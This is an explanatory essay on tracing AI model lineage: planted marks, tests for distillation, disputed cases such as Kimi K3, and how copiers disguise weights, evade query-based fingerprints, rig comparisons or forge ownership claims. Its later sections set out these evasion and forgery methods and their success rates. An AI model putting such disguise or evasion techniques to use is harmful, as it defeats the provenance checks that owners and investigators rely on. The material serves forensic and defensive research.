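The marks in a leaked model have the same weakness as the Cobalt Strike number. Once B's copy is on the internet, everyone who downloads it has B's marks, so an analyst can use them to identify where the leak began but not who is running the model now. Any analyst can find and edit the Cobalt Strike number in a sample. A model's marks are secret, so they are harder to find and change, but outsiders can't use them to group models unless the owner shares the key.

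Marks can also help establish the order of descent, which similarity scores usually can't. Suppose developer P publishes a marked model, developer A fine-tunes it and adds its own marks, and a third model contains both sets. Both P and A could claim to be its source. P can settle the dispute by showing that its marks are in A's model, while A's marks are missing from P's release.

### Models released without a mark

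The main limitation is that nobody can add a mark to files that other people have already downloaded, so marking a later version does not help trace copies of an earlier one. A suspect model may lack a mark because its parent never had one.

None of the accusers in the Solar, Pangu and Rio disputes produced a planted mark. The accusations against Upstage (Solar) and Huawei (Pangu) came from third parties, who would not have had the key even if Zhipu or Alibaba had planted a mark. MiniCPM's developers had unpublished bamboo-slip data that worked much like a mark, although they had collected it for another purpose. A buyer who wants to check a product against every public model can't count on developers happening to have such data, and would need keys from all of them.

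## Deciding whether a model was trained on another model's answers

Finding no match between two models' weights can clear a developer of copying weights, but not of distillation, because a model trained on another model's answers (the student) need not share any weights with that other model (the teacher). Outsiders often can't compare the weights anyway, because the alleged teacher is a commercial model whose weights are secret.

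When an investigator has only the models' answers to compare, similarities can come from shared training data. The student model may also have learned from the teacher's replies that people posted on the web, without its developer ever querying the teacher. Or both models may have learned from a third model. A good case has to rule out these explanations or show directly that the developer collected the teacher's replies for training.

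### The teacher's traffic logs

A company that sells access to a model can examine the requests it receives. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, looks for traffic whose volume, structure and focus differ from normal use, according to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. In February 2026 it accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI of generating more than 16 million exchanges through thousands of fraudulent accounts, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026).

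Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) extends the accusation to seven Chinese laboratories. The company attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. Each request contained a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning before its answer. Anthropic says that Alibaba turned the transcripts into training data for three versions of Qwen. The instruction is stronger evidence than the volume, because a popular app can also send millions of requests.

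Logs are weaker evidence of who sent the requests. Anthropic says the laboratories use proxy services that open accounts under false identities, and that some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Laboratories also buy saved conversations from resellers, and then the logs lead only to the reseller. AFCEA, a military communications association, reports that American security agencies have given a similar warning about intermediaries that scramble information about users.

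Logs also don't record what happened to a reply after it left the company's servers. Someone who collected millions of replies probably wanted them for training, but proving it requires evidence from the student model or from inside the accused company. Outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's logs, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. It also used its February disclosure to argue for export controls on chips.

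### Watermarks that pass into the student

A statistical watermark biases a model's text towards a secretly chosen half of the vocabulary. If the teacher's text is watermarked, a student trained on it may learn some of that bias, and someone with the key can then look for it in the student's writing.

The trace is likely to be faint. Suppose the student picks favoured tokens 52% of the time instead of 50%. In 200 tokens the expected excess is 4, well within the typical random deviation of 7. In 20,000 tokens the expected excess is 400 and the typical deviation only 71, so the bias is easy to detect. The investigator should count repeated phrases once, because repetitions add no new evidence.

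A trace like this shows that the student learned from the teacher's text, but not how the student's developer obtained it. The trace exists only if the teacher's owner watermarked the text. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that training can often weaken or remove the trace.

### Comparing the suspect with an earlier version

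Rawat and colleagues' own method needs no watermark. It measures how well the suspect model predicts text by several possible teachers, using the loss, or average prediction error per token. The lowest loss does not reliably point to the teacher, because some models write text that is easy for everyone to predict. The method therefore subtracts the suspect's loss from that of a reference model, usually an earlier version of the suspect:

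score = loss of the reference model − loss of the suspect

In this invented example, the suspect predicts A's text best, but it has improved far more on B's.

| Possible teacher | Reference model's loss | Suspect's loss | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| B | 1.20 | 0.85 | 0.35 |

The researchers distilled 24 small students from three teachers and kept the 19 that had improved on standard mathematics tests. Their method picked the right teacher from four candidates for all 19. It also picked DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates as the teacher of seven published models known to have learned from it. The test questions differed from the training questions, as they would in most investigations. However, giving the teacher unusual instructions during distillation reduced accuracy on four students to 50%.

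Rawat and colleagues also require the leading candidate to beat the runner-up by a minimum margin on two sets of questions, in case none of the candidates is the teacher. They set the margin using some of the models and tested it on the rest. To measure false detections, they removed the true teacher from the list and counted how often the method named another candidate.

| Models left out when setting the margin | Distilled students detected | False detections |
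| --- | --- | --- |
| One student at a time | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| All students of one teacher | 13 of 19 | 5 of 19 |
| One published student of DeepSeek-R1 at a time | 6 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

The middle row is the closest to a real accusation in which nobody has studied the teacher this way, and its false-detection rate is 26%. Where the table shows zero errors in 19, the true rate could still be as high as about 15%. Every model tested had been distilled from some teacher, so the results don't show how often the method would accuse a developer that had used none.

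The method also depends on reasoning traces, the working that some models write before their final answers. When given only DeepSeek-R1's answers, without its traces, the method failed to identify it as the teacher of any of the seven models. Customers can't see the traces of many commercial models, so the models' owners can run the test but outsiders usually can't.

Rawat and colleagues also applied the method to open questions. Alibaba's QwQ-32B had moved closest to DeepSeek-R1, which came out between QwQ's preview and its final version. DeepSeek-R1 had itself moved towards OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview, though the reference model was a much older DeepSeek model. The researchers call these results preliminary, partly because the possible teachers may have learned from one another. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of distillation.

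### Training models for comparison

Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, a short conference paper, build a baseline by training models that are known to be distilled or independent:

1. Take 500 questions that the suspect's developer sent to the teacher, and collect the teacher's reasoning for each.
2. Train 50 models on the teacher's reasoning and another 50 on standard answers from elsewhere. Each model sees a random half of the questions.
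3. For each question, measure how well every model predicts the teacher's reasoning. Calculate log(P₁/P₂), where P₁ is the likelihood of the suspect's result among the distilled models and P₂ its likelihood among the independent ones.
4. Add up these values over all the questions. Count how many independent models have a total at least as high as the suspect's, add 1 and divide by 51 to get a p-value.

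A single question provides very little evidence, with an AUC of 0.67, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations between the means of two bell curves. When scores are added across questions, the gap between the totals grows in proportion to the number of questions, while the random spread grows only with its square root. If the questions were independent, 500 of them would widen the gap to about 13 standard deviations.

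In the experiment, Qwen2.5-7B was the teacher and the suspects were versions of Llama-3.2-3B. The test identified every distilled suspect at a false-match rate of about 2%, the lowest rate measurable with 50 independent models. This is the best result among the recent studies, but the investigator must have the suspect developer's queries and know roughly how the developer trained the model. Training 100 copies of a frontier model would also be extremely expensive.

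The controls are also limited because the independent models learned from standard answers, not from another model's reasoning. A model trained on a different reasoning model's output might look more like the distilled group, but the experiment did not include one.

An investigator without logs might try to identify which questions a student model saw. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that distilled models choose more of their tokens with near-certainty when answering questions from their training data. This could help find suitable questions, but the method assumes the model is already known to be distilled.

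### When a model gives another model's name

AI models often give the wrong name when asked who they are. In a survey described in *Some models don’t identify with their official name*, 38 of 102 models reported another identity. Many people nonetheless take it as a sign of distillation when a model gives the name of a competitor's model. In *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, for instance, thezvi infers that Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 learned from Claude, partly from its tendency to identify as Claude.

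*Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* describes an experiment in which researchers trained the base model OLMo-3-32B on Claude Sonnet 4's answers to 1,000 everyday questions, after removing every answer that mentioned a model or an AI company. The trained model claimed to be Claude in 52.8% of its replies to identity questions, compared with 2.8% after training on human answers to the same questions. This is probably because OLMo had already seen text by and about Claude on the web and had learned to associate Claude's style with its name. Rewriting the answers in crude "caveman" English removed nearly all of the effect in two of three other models.

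Distillation can therefore make a model give its teacher's name even if the developer deletes the name from the data. But training on the human answers, with no GPT text added, also increased how often OLMo claimed to be a GPT model, from 25.6% to 45.5%. Developers can also train wrong names away, so neither a wrong name nor a right one is strong evidence. Rio calling itself Nex was convincing mainly because its weights also matched Nex's.

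In *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* (July 2026), Berczi and Kim looked for traces beyond a name. They tested seven models, including GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, which Moonshot had just released. They added one line to the hidden instructions, such as "You are Claude", and measured what else changed.

GLM's answers changed most on six questions about subjects that China censors. It gave uncensored answers 17% of the time under its normal identity and 85% of the time when told it was Claude. Telling GLM that its developer was a Western laboratory had a similar effect, with 62% to 81% of answers uncensored, compared with 27% when it was told that its developer was a Beijing laboratory. The Claude result therefore isn't necessarily a sign of a hidden Claude personality. GLM seems to have learned that models from different countries answer these questions differently, which it could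 have picked up from ordinary web text.

Style was a more specific clue. In tests of honesty, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used phrases such as "I want to be direct with you" in 88% of its replies, while GPT-5.2 never used them. GLM's rate rose from 12% to 42% when it was told it was Claude. But GLM also overused expressions that Sonnet rarely used in these tests, as if it were imitating a stereotype of Claude.

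Kimi K3 behaved differently. With no instructions, it called itself Claude in 4 of 10 replies on 17 July, but its use of the Claude-like phrases stayed at 11% whether or not the researchers told it that it was Claude. By 20 July, it no longer called itself Claude in any of 40 further replies, and Berczi and Kim suspect Moonshot had changed something in the service. They conclude that Claude's identity is present in both models' weights, but that this is "not proof of a distillation".

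### The accusation against Kimi K3

On 22 July 2026, about a week after K3's release, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. He wrote on X that the government had "information" about this, and that Moonshot had built an internal platform for switching between access methods to avoid detection. His statements quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) include no logs or test results.

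NDTV reported that Moonshot had not responded. It also quoted ChrisGPT, a pseudonymous commentator, who objected that Moonshot was already evaluating K3 internally by April or May, before Fable 5 had been available long enough for anyone to distil it. If that is true, Fable 5 can't have shaped K3's early training. But developers often continue training after internal tests begin, and could add another model's answers then. The objection also doesn't address whether K3 was trained on answers from earlier Claude models. Neither Kratsios nor ChrisGPT offered evidence that outsiders could check.

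K3 calling itself Claude is weak evidence for the claim about Fable in particular, because an earlier Kimi model did the same. China-US Focus' *The Identity Crisis* (2026) described that model introducing itself as Claude in March, months before K3. K3's uneven test results are not much stronger evidence. The British government's AI Security Institute found that K3 did much worse than leading American models at exploiting security flaws. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 mostly on Claude's answers about other subjects, but K3 would show the same weakness if Moonshot had paid little attention to hacking.

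More detailed accusations followed in September. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused Moonshot and five other companies of extracting capabilities from American models, and listed the models each had targeted. Two days later, Anthropic accused Moonshot of secretly answering some Kimi users' requests with Claude and saving the exchanges for training.

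This accusation could also explain some of the wrong names, since Claude would be correct to call itself Claude. The explanation fits K3 less well, because Berczi and Kim cite tests by Ryan Greenblatt in which K3 produced dated version names that real Claude models never use for themselves. Running a downloaded copy of K3 would settle whether the name comes from the model or from Moonshot's service.

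Anthropic says in its September report that one distillation case involved a Fable- or Mythos-class model, and that it saw no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. Somebody therefore probably tried to distil Fable, but the introduction to the report does not identify the laboratory. Together, the accusations make it likely that Moonshot collected Claude's answers on a large scale. The evidence that Fable's answers were used to train K3 is much weaker and consists mainly of Kratsios's assertion.

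### JoyIn and GPT-6 Astra

On 10 September the Chinese robotics startup JoyIn accused OpenAI of distilling its AI systems and copying its website's design for the launch of GPT-6 Astra. *In the Wild West of AI, Everybody Is Accusing Everybody Else* (Wright, 2026) describes this as the first known case of a Chinese developer accusing an American one of distillation. JoyIn's chief executive, Guo Renjie, wrote that the company had begun the process of filing a lawsuit. To support the distillation claim, JoyIn would need something like logs of OpenAI's queries to its model, or a suitably controlled comparison of the two models' answers. A similar website design is not evidence of how OpenAI trained Astra.

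By late October, Astra was instead the alleged teacher. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) describes reports that the two Chinese companies had trained newer models on Astra's outputs after Anthropic tightened its defences. The allegations come largely from anonymous sources and American AI companies, and no public technical evidence supports them. OpenAI could test the claim better than outsiders because it has Astra's full reasoning and could use the two companies' earlier open models as references.

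## How each kind of evidence holds up against disguise and forgery

Most of the tests described so far used models whose developers were not trying to hide the parent model. The developers fine-tuned, pruned or merged a model to make it more useful, and any damage to the evidence was a side effect. A publisher who wants to conceal a model's parent can deliberately choose changes that damage the evidence, so a method that survives every ordinary modification may still fail against disguise.

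*Identifying Authorship Style in Malicious Binaries* (Gray, Sgandurra and Cavallaro, 2021), a survey of methods for working out who wrote a piece of malware, distinguishes attacks that prevent the analyst from identifying an author from attacks that point to the wrong one. Framing a particular group takes more skill than hiding, which the survey treats as unsophisticated because most malware authors try to stay anonymous anyway.

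The publisher of a copied model can similarly make it look as if it has no known parent, or as if it descends from a permitted model instead of a forbidden one. An accuser can also rig a comparison so that a rival's independent model appears to be a copy.

### Accidental and aimed changes

Shao and colleagues' LeaFBench benchmark and the tests by Zeng and colleagues use modifications that developers make for ordinary reasons, so these modifications have no particular tendency to change a model's fingerprint.

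Suppose a score adds up a million weights, each multiplied by 1 or −1. If training moves the weights a distance δ in a direction unrelated to those signs, the score typically changes by about δ. Someone who knows the signs can move the weights the same distance in the most damaging direction and change the score by √1,000,000 × δ, or 1,000 times as much.

A secret key protects a planted mark by hiding that direction. Most fingerprints use public formulas, so a disguiser can calculate a modified copy's fingerprint before releasing it. These fingerprints are secure only if any change large enough to defeat them also damages the model.

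### Disguising a model whose files are public

Rearranging a model's weights defeats a direct comparison of them but barely changes the model's outputs. In *SELF*, Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025) reordered the internal coordinates of OPT-1.3B, a small open model. This changed the query and key matrices drastically but shifted the model's output scores by less than 0.0001.

The paper's own fingerprint, also called SELF, barely changed when the weights were rearranged. It multiplies the query and key matrices in two ways, then takes the 256 largest singular values of one product and the 256 largest eigenvalues of the other. (An eigenvalue measures how much a matrix stretches a vector whose direction it leaves unchanged.) SELF does this for the first eight layers, rescales each list to a standard size and adds up the differences between the two models' lists. A total below 24 counts as a match. The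 reordered copy was 0.005 from the original, and a copy with a different rearrangement of its attention weights was 0.026 away. The closest unrelated model to Llama-2-7B was 34.5 away.

Someone who copies a model wants it to keep working, which rules out most changes to its weights. Zeng and colleagues prove that if the attention scores have to stay the same, only a few kinds of rearrangement are possible, and they designed AWM to undo or ignore all of these. The comparison takes less than 30 seconds on one consumer graphics card.

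The proof depends on its assumptions, though. Zhu and colleagues' rotation of Llama-type models falls outside the changes that Zeng and colleagues consider workable. *FNF* (2026), which compares patterns of activity inside two models, describes another disguise, "weight repackaging", and reports that its method survives it. Researchers are evidently still finding new disguises. The proof also assumes that the copier wants to keep attention scores identical, and the experiments cover only ordinary modification, so neither covers a copier who accepts slightly worse performance for a better disguise.

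Zhang and colleagues tested SELF on Llama-2-7B, assuming an opponent who knew exactly how the method worked. They trained a copy of the model to move its fingerprint away from the original's. The distance between the two fingerprints stayed below 17, which still counts as a match, even after the copy had become much worse at predicting text.

They then tried to make the copy look like a descendant of Qwen2.5-7B. The forgery failed, as the copy ended up at a distance of 6.1 from Llama and 52.7 from Qwen. By then the copy's perplexity on one standard test had reached 4,071, which is about the uncertainty of choosing each token from 4,071 equally likely ones. Zhang and colleagues consider anything above 60 unacceptable for a model of this size.

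These results are encouraging, but the researchers tested their own method on one model with short training runs, and a patient opponent might find a better attack. The evasion attempt reached about 70% of the threshold, and some descendants come close to it without any attempt at disguise. A heavily pruned version of Llama-2-7B scored 23.3, just under the threshold of 24. Zhang and colleagues chose that threshold partly because it gave the highest accuracy on LeaFBench, so the reported accuracy of 99.6% is probably optimistic. An investigator should treat a score near the threshold as inconclusive and run a second method that examines other parts of the model.

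Zhu and colleagues' test of hidden units is a good choice for detecting disguised copies, since it still found matches after they had replaced and retrained every feed-forward part of a copied model. A publisher can also escape detection by using very little of the parent, but then gains little from it. SELF, HuRef and REEF all missed one merged model that contained only a small share of TinyLlama.

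### Disguising a model behind a service

An investigator who can only query a suspect model gets every piece of evidence through its operator. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) reports that a hostile operator could evade every check in eight of ten query-based schemes, 94% of checks in another and 65% in the last, while keeping the model nearly as useful. The tests did not include methods that compare weights.

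The ten schemes use planted marks or specially designed prompts, and none compares answers to ordinary questions. A host might find ordinary questions harder to single out, but hidden instructions and fine-tuning already make such comparisons less reliable, so there is little reason to expect them to withstand a determined opponent.

Malware analysts have the advantage that malware usually has to run on a victim's computer, where somebody can capture the file. A copied model can stay on its operator's servers indefinitely, where outsiders see only its replies. A check that finds no match on a hostile service is therefore almost no evidence of independence, but a match is still evidence of descent, provided that the accuser did not rig the check.

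### Rigging a fingerprint comparison

HuRef and REEF need input text as well as weights, and a dishonest accuser can manipulate that text. Zhang and colleagues used REEF to compare Llama-2-7B with seven unrelated models on five collections of text. The scores ranged from 0.19 to 0.24 with one collection and from 0.59 to 0.68 with another. An accuser could report only the higher scores and present them as a sign of copying.

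Control pairs would expose this trick, because all seven unrelated models scored high on the same text. A more deliberate forgery is harder to catch. Zhang and colleagues used a computer search to find inputs that raised the HuRef similarity between Llama-2-7B and the unrelated Qwen1.5-7B from 28% to 95%, without changing either model. Because the search targeted that pair, other unrelated models might still score low on those inputs, and the control pairs would then seem to confirm the accusation.

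To prevent this, someone other than the accuser should choose the text before anyone sees the scores. Methods that use only the weights, such as SELF and AWM, avoid the problem. An accuser could still pick whichever of several methods gave the highest score, so the investigator should also choose a method and threshold in advance.

### False ownership claims

Ownership checks that rely on a model's answers can be abused in a similar way. In a typical scheme, an accuser gives a judge a set of inputs with unusual answers, and the judge checks whether the suspect model gives the same answers. A dated cryptographic record shows that the accuser chose the inputs before the suspect model existed.

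*False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, a USENIX Security paper by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), shows that for image classifiers, a dated record isn't enough to prove ownership. Small changes to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it, and the altered picture, called an adversarial example, often fools other classifiers that learned the same task independently. A dishonest accuser can register such pictures as its own model's private marks, then wait for someone else's model to make the same mistakes.

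The group surveyed 16 ownership schemes and attacked six, using 100 pictures for each claim. False claims pass easily if the judge's threshold is just above what independent models score, but a threshold near the score of an exact copy misses modified copies. Liu and colleagues considered a threshold between these two to be the most realistic. At that setting, false claims succeeded against all six schemes on all three collections of pictures.

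One target was Amazon's commercial face-analysis service, Rekognition, whose design and training data the group knew nothing about. For five of the schemes, Rekognition returned the accuser's chosen answers for about 68% of the pictures, which was above the compromise thresholds of 3% to 56%. The claim also passed under the sixth scheme, which uses a different measure. Preparing the pictures took 9 to 19 minutes on one processor, plus the time to train between two and ten extra models. Most of the false claims still succeeded with the strictest thresholds, although one scheme rejected them on two of the three collections.

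*FIT-Print* (2025) responds with targeted fingerprints, which require a specific wrong answer chosen in advance instead of accepting any mistake. A specified wrong answer is usually harder to carry over from one model to another. But Liu and colleagues had already attacked two targeted schemes. When the accuser and suspect used different designs and data, the suspect matched 69% of specified answers on one collection of pictures, compared with 94% when any wrong answer counted. On another collection, the figures were 88% for specified answers and 73% for any wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that targeting makes false claims harder but does not prevent them.

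Liu and colleagues discuss several other defences:

- The judge can train independent models and try the accuser's inputs on them. If these models match as well, the inputs prove nothing. An accuser who makes repeated claims might learn how to get past this check, so the judge should limit them.
- The judge can choose the inputs. This works well for fingerprints because the judge is needed only when a dispute arises. For planted marks, every developer would have to involve the judge before releasing a model.
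- Developers can train their own models to resist adversarial examples. In one experiment, this cut false matches from 94% to 33%, but it also reduced the model's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%.

These experiments did not include language models. TRAP and ProFLingo also search for inputs that produce unusual answers, so the same objection applies to them unless tests on independent models show otherwise. Chain & Hash leaves an accuser less room to cheat, since a hash selects the answers. The accuser still writes the questions, so a judge should try them on unmarked models before accepting a match.

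### Forged file details

File details are the easiest evidence to forge, because anyone can edit them without affecting how the model works.

Investigators can catch a forged clue by checking it against the rest of the program. In February 2018, malware called Olympic Destroyer disrupted computer systems at the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Part of its file header, which records the tools used to build a program, was identical to the same part in malware from the Lazarus Group. But Kaspersky found that the header listed an older compiler than the one that had produced the code, and concluded that the attackers had copied it to incriminate Lazarus. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

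A malware file's header is separate from its code, just as a model's configuration file is separate from its weights. If the configuration file lists one parent model but the weights match another, the investigator should trust the weights.

### Comparing the five kinds of evidence

"Untested" means that the studies covered so far report no deliberate attempt.

| Evidence | What defeats it | Cost to the disguiser | Can someone forge it? | Nearest malware counterpart |
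| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| File checks | Editing names and settings | Almost no skill or compute, no loss of quality | Yes, easily | Headers and other metadata |
| Direct weight comparison | Reordering, rescaling or rotating weights | Some mathematics, little compute, no loss of quality | Untested | Comparing files byte by byte |
| Invariant fingerprints | Long training defeats HuRef; SELF, HuRef and REEF all missed a merge with only a small share of the parent; deliberate attacks on SELF failed | Long training needs heavy compute; a small share of the parent brings little benefit; deliberate attacks on SELF ruined the model, and the cost of a successful one is unknown | Changing the weights failed against SELF; choosing the input text worked on HuRef | Comparing what functions compute |
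| Answers | Specially designed prompts: a hostile host. Ordinary questions: untested | Little loss of quality for designed prompts; otherwise untested | Yes for image classifiers; untested for language models | Watching what a program does when it runs |
| Planted marks | In replies: a hostile host. In weights: reordering, until someone undoes it | Little loss of quality in replies; none from reordering | Yes for image classifiers; Chain & Hash makes it harder | The Cobalt Strike watermark |

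### Whether weights are harder to disguise than code

Malware authors have three main ways to hide shared code. Packing is easy and automatic, and it defeats YARA rules until someone unpacks the sample. Gray and colleagues note that software can unpack the most common formats, though most packed samples still need manual work. Recompiling with different settings is also easy, but only for someone who has the source code. Rewriting a program removes much more of the evidence but takes programming and testing time.

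Rearranging a model's weights is similar to packing malware. It takes little effort, doesn't change the model's behaviour and stops simple comparisons from working, but an investigator with the right method can still trace the model to its base.

Weights may be harder to disguise than code because nobody can rewrite them by hand. A programmer can read what a function does and write a new one that does the same job, but billions of weights can only be replaced through more training, and even a great deal of training leaves traces. AWM, for example, still matched Qwen2.5-Coder to its base model after 5.5 trillion tokens of further training. That training took about 2.5 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, by the usual estimate of six per weight per token, or around 175,000 hours on a single NVIDIA H100 processor running at 40% of its peak speed. Language models may also be making code easier to rewrite,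 which would widen the difference.

On the other hand, a malware author risks breaking the program with each change and may have to disguise it again whenever antivirus companies recognise the new version. The publisher of a copied model may need to rearrange the weights only once, and can easily check that the outputs are unchanged. Packed code is often recognisable as packed, but rearranged weights look like any others, so an investigator who runs only a direct comparison may have no reason to suspect a disguise.

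A copier can also avoid inheriting weights by training a different model on the original's answers. This is the closest equivalent to rewriting a program from its description, and it can cost much less than training from scratch. But the new model may be weaker, and the original's owner may notice the queries.

Weights seem harder to disguise than code if the investigator has the files and uses more than one invariant method. The evidence is thin, because attackers have tested malware analysis for decades, while the direct attacks on SELF came from a single research group. If the investigator can only query a hostile service, a model is easier to disguise than code.

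### A true lineage that points to the wrong culprit

Forging a close match between weights is difficult without the original weights. An attempt to give Llama-2-7B a Qwen fingerprint failed even though the researchers had both models' files. A close match to an unpublished model is therefore strong evidence that someone obtained its weights or those of a descendant.

The simplest way to produce a fingerprint that matches an open model is to download its weights and build on them. Somebody who wanted to cast suspicion on Alibaba could build a harmful system from Qwen, and every sound test would correctly show that it descends from Qwen. The investigator would be wrong only in holding Alibaba responsible for what the system did. Defences against forgery would not prevent that mistake, because the match is genuine.

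Malware analysts have the same difficulty with tools that many groups use. In Gray and colleagues' list of ten prominent hacking groups, Emissary Panda has 3 tools of its own and 12 that it shares with others. Researchers associate Turla with Russia and Oil Rig with Iran, but both groups use PsExec, a Microsoft program for running commands on other computers. Correctly identifying PsExec in an attack therefore does not show which of them was responsible.

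## From a lineage match to a responsible party

Chang and colleagues separate the ancestry of a model's weights from who released the model and who controls the system that runs it. For example, if a bank's customer assistant uses a Nemotron model that NVIDIA trained from Qwen, the weights trace back to Alibaba, but NVIDIA released the model and the bank controls the assistant.

When nobody knows who altered or released a model, its ancestry can help identify them. How much it helps depends on how many people could have obtained the parent model.

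### Public base models and private checkpoints

Matching a model to a popular open base model is like matching malware to a public attack tool that many hacking groups share. Cisco gives the example of Composer 2, a model that the coding company Cursor built partly on Moonshot's Kimi 2.5. Few people could have had an unreleased checkpoint, so a match to one is more like the match to private source code that linked WannaCry to the Lazarus Group.

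Bayes' rule shows how far a match should change an existing suspicion. Let p be the probability, before the comparison, that the suspect made the model. Let a be the probability of finding this match if the suspect made it, and b the probability if someone else did. After the match, the probability that the suspect made the model is

(p × a) / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

In a hypothetical case, an anonymous account publishes a model tuned to write fraudulent emails, and other evidence gives a 10% probability that a certain group made it. The weights match an open base model that the group would certainly use, but 40% of the other candidates use it too. The probability rises to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4), or about 22%. If the weights instead match a private checkpoint that the group holds and only 1% of the other candidates could hold, the probability rises to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01), or about 92%.

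The table shows how these results change with the assumptions.

| Situation | Suspicion before | Chance of match if the group made it | Chance if someone else did | Suspicion after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Popular base model | 10% | 100% | 40% | 22% |
| Private checkpoint | 10% | 100% | 1% | 92% |
| Private checkpoint that the group would use only half the time | 10% | 50% | 1% | 85% |
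| Private checkpoint, test with 2% false matches | 10% | 100% | 3% | 79% |
| Checkpoint leaked to 20% of the others | 10% | 100% | 20% | 36% |
| Private checkpoint, weaker initial suspicion | 1% | 100% | 1% | 50% |

The last row shows that if there was little reason to suspect the group before the match, the match only makes its involvement about as likely as not, even when only 1% of other candidates could hold the checkpoint. A common mistake is to conclude from the 1% figure that the group is 99% likely to be responsible.

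The test's error rate also limits the conclusion. With 2% false matches, the probability could not exceed 85% even if nobody else had the checkpoint, because the match might be wrong.

The initial 10% has to come from evidence other than the match. If investigators suspected the group because it is known for using that base model, putting the match into the formula would count the same fact twice. The percentage of "others" also has to reflect how plausible each candidate is, so a rival criminal group with a copy of the checkpoint should count for more than a hobbyist with one.

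### Narrowing the field

A match to a later fine-tune is usually more informative than a match to its base. If only 2% of the other candidates would use a particular fine-tune, and the group certainly would, a match to it raises the 10% suspicion to 85% instead of 22%. To establish such a match, the investigator first has to subtract the base model's weights, as in the Rio case. A planted mark unique to one copy can narrow the candidates further, to the people who had that copy.

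Records outside the model can lead to a person. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026) lists the traces that each stage of an AI system's life may leave. Someone who rents processors for training may leave a contract, payments and usage logs with the provider. A system's settings may contain access keys or service accounts, which connect it to whoever set up the outside services it depends on. Version histories and saved checkpoints show how the model changed. Many of these records exist in more than one place, so they may survive after a suspect deletes their own copy.

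An upload account is useful in the same way, but only if the investigator can connect it to a person. The account name may be false, or somebody may have stolen the password. The strongest case combines several records, such as a payment for processors, a training log from those processors, and a final checkpoint whose hash matches the uploaded file.

Staeves and colleagues also assess existing forensic techniques. They consider them good enough to trace training data to its source through access logs and payments, but say that deciding whether a model is the product of theft requires new ones. Comparing weights can already show that someone copied a model, but not whether they had permission, which depends on licences, contracts and how they obtained the files.

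Intent is even harder to establish. Developers often try many training settings and keep whichever works best, so Staeves and colleagues conclude that a model's behaviour alone rarely shows whether someone introduced a property on purpose. A model that writes fraudulent emails may come from a criminal, or from a careless developer who trained it to obey every request. Messages, design documents and the choice of training data are better evidence of the developer's intent.

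### Recognising the same fine-tuner

Malware analysts sometimes link two attacks through a programmer's habits. The equivalent for AI would be showing that the same person or team fine-tuned two models, even if they used different names. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this. The closest research is on identifying training data.

Rane (2026), in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, made 36 fine-tunes of a small Qwen model, two on each of 18 public datasets. A simple classifier trained on one fine-tune per dataset correctly identified the dataset behind the other every time from statistics of the weight changes, and 94% of the time from the model's outputs alone. Random guessing would be right about 6% of the time. When Rane added a third fine-tune for each dataset, mostly trained on different examples, accuracy stayed at 98% or higher. The traces therefore seem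 to come from the dataset's general character rather than from particular examples.

The classifier was much less accurate at identifying the subject of a dataset that wasn't used in its training. Choosing among five subjects, such as medicine and computer code, it was right 64% of the time from outputs and 42% from weights, compared with 20% for guessing. Because the fine-tunes came in pairs, the result from weights could still be due to chance.

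Rane used almost identical training settings for the 36 fine-tunes, so the experiment can't show whether different people leave recognisable traces. A further test suggests that the settings themselves leave traces. A weight-based classifier trained on fine-tunes of one LoRA rank labelled all five fine-tunes of a higher rank as medical, although only one was. But a person can change settings from one model to the next, and two strangers may copy theirs from the same tutorial. Matching settings would therefore be weak evidence of a common author, much like a shared compiler in two malware samples.

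Two other methods try to recover information about the training data. *WARP* (2026) estimates from a model's weights how much of each kind of data went into its fine-tuning. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) searches for text that would train the starting model as effectively as the real data did. It needs the starting weights and details of the training method, and the text it finds may differ from what the developer used.

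The earlier calculation also applies to datasets. If thousands of people use a public dataset, finding traces of it in a model rules out few candidates. Traces of a private dataset could rule out many more, as MiniCPM's bamboo-slip images did. The investigator would still have to consider whether someone had shared or stolen the data, or trained on the answers of a model that had learned from it.

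### NVIDIA's Nemotron and Alibaba's Qwen

In an August 2026 study for Cisco and VAIL, Chang and colleagues tested whether signs of a model's ancestry remain after another company trains it further and releases it under a new name. They chose NVIDIA's Nemotron models because, according to the company's documents, some took their base weights from Qwen, some from Meta's Llama, and others from NVIDIA's own models.

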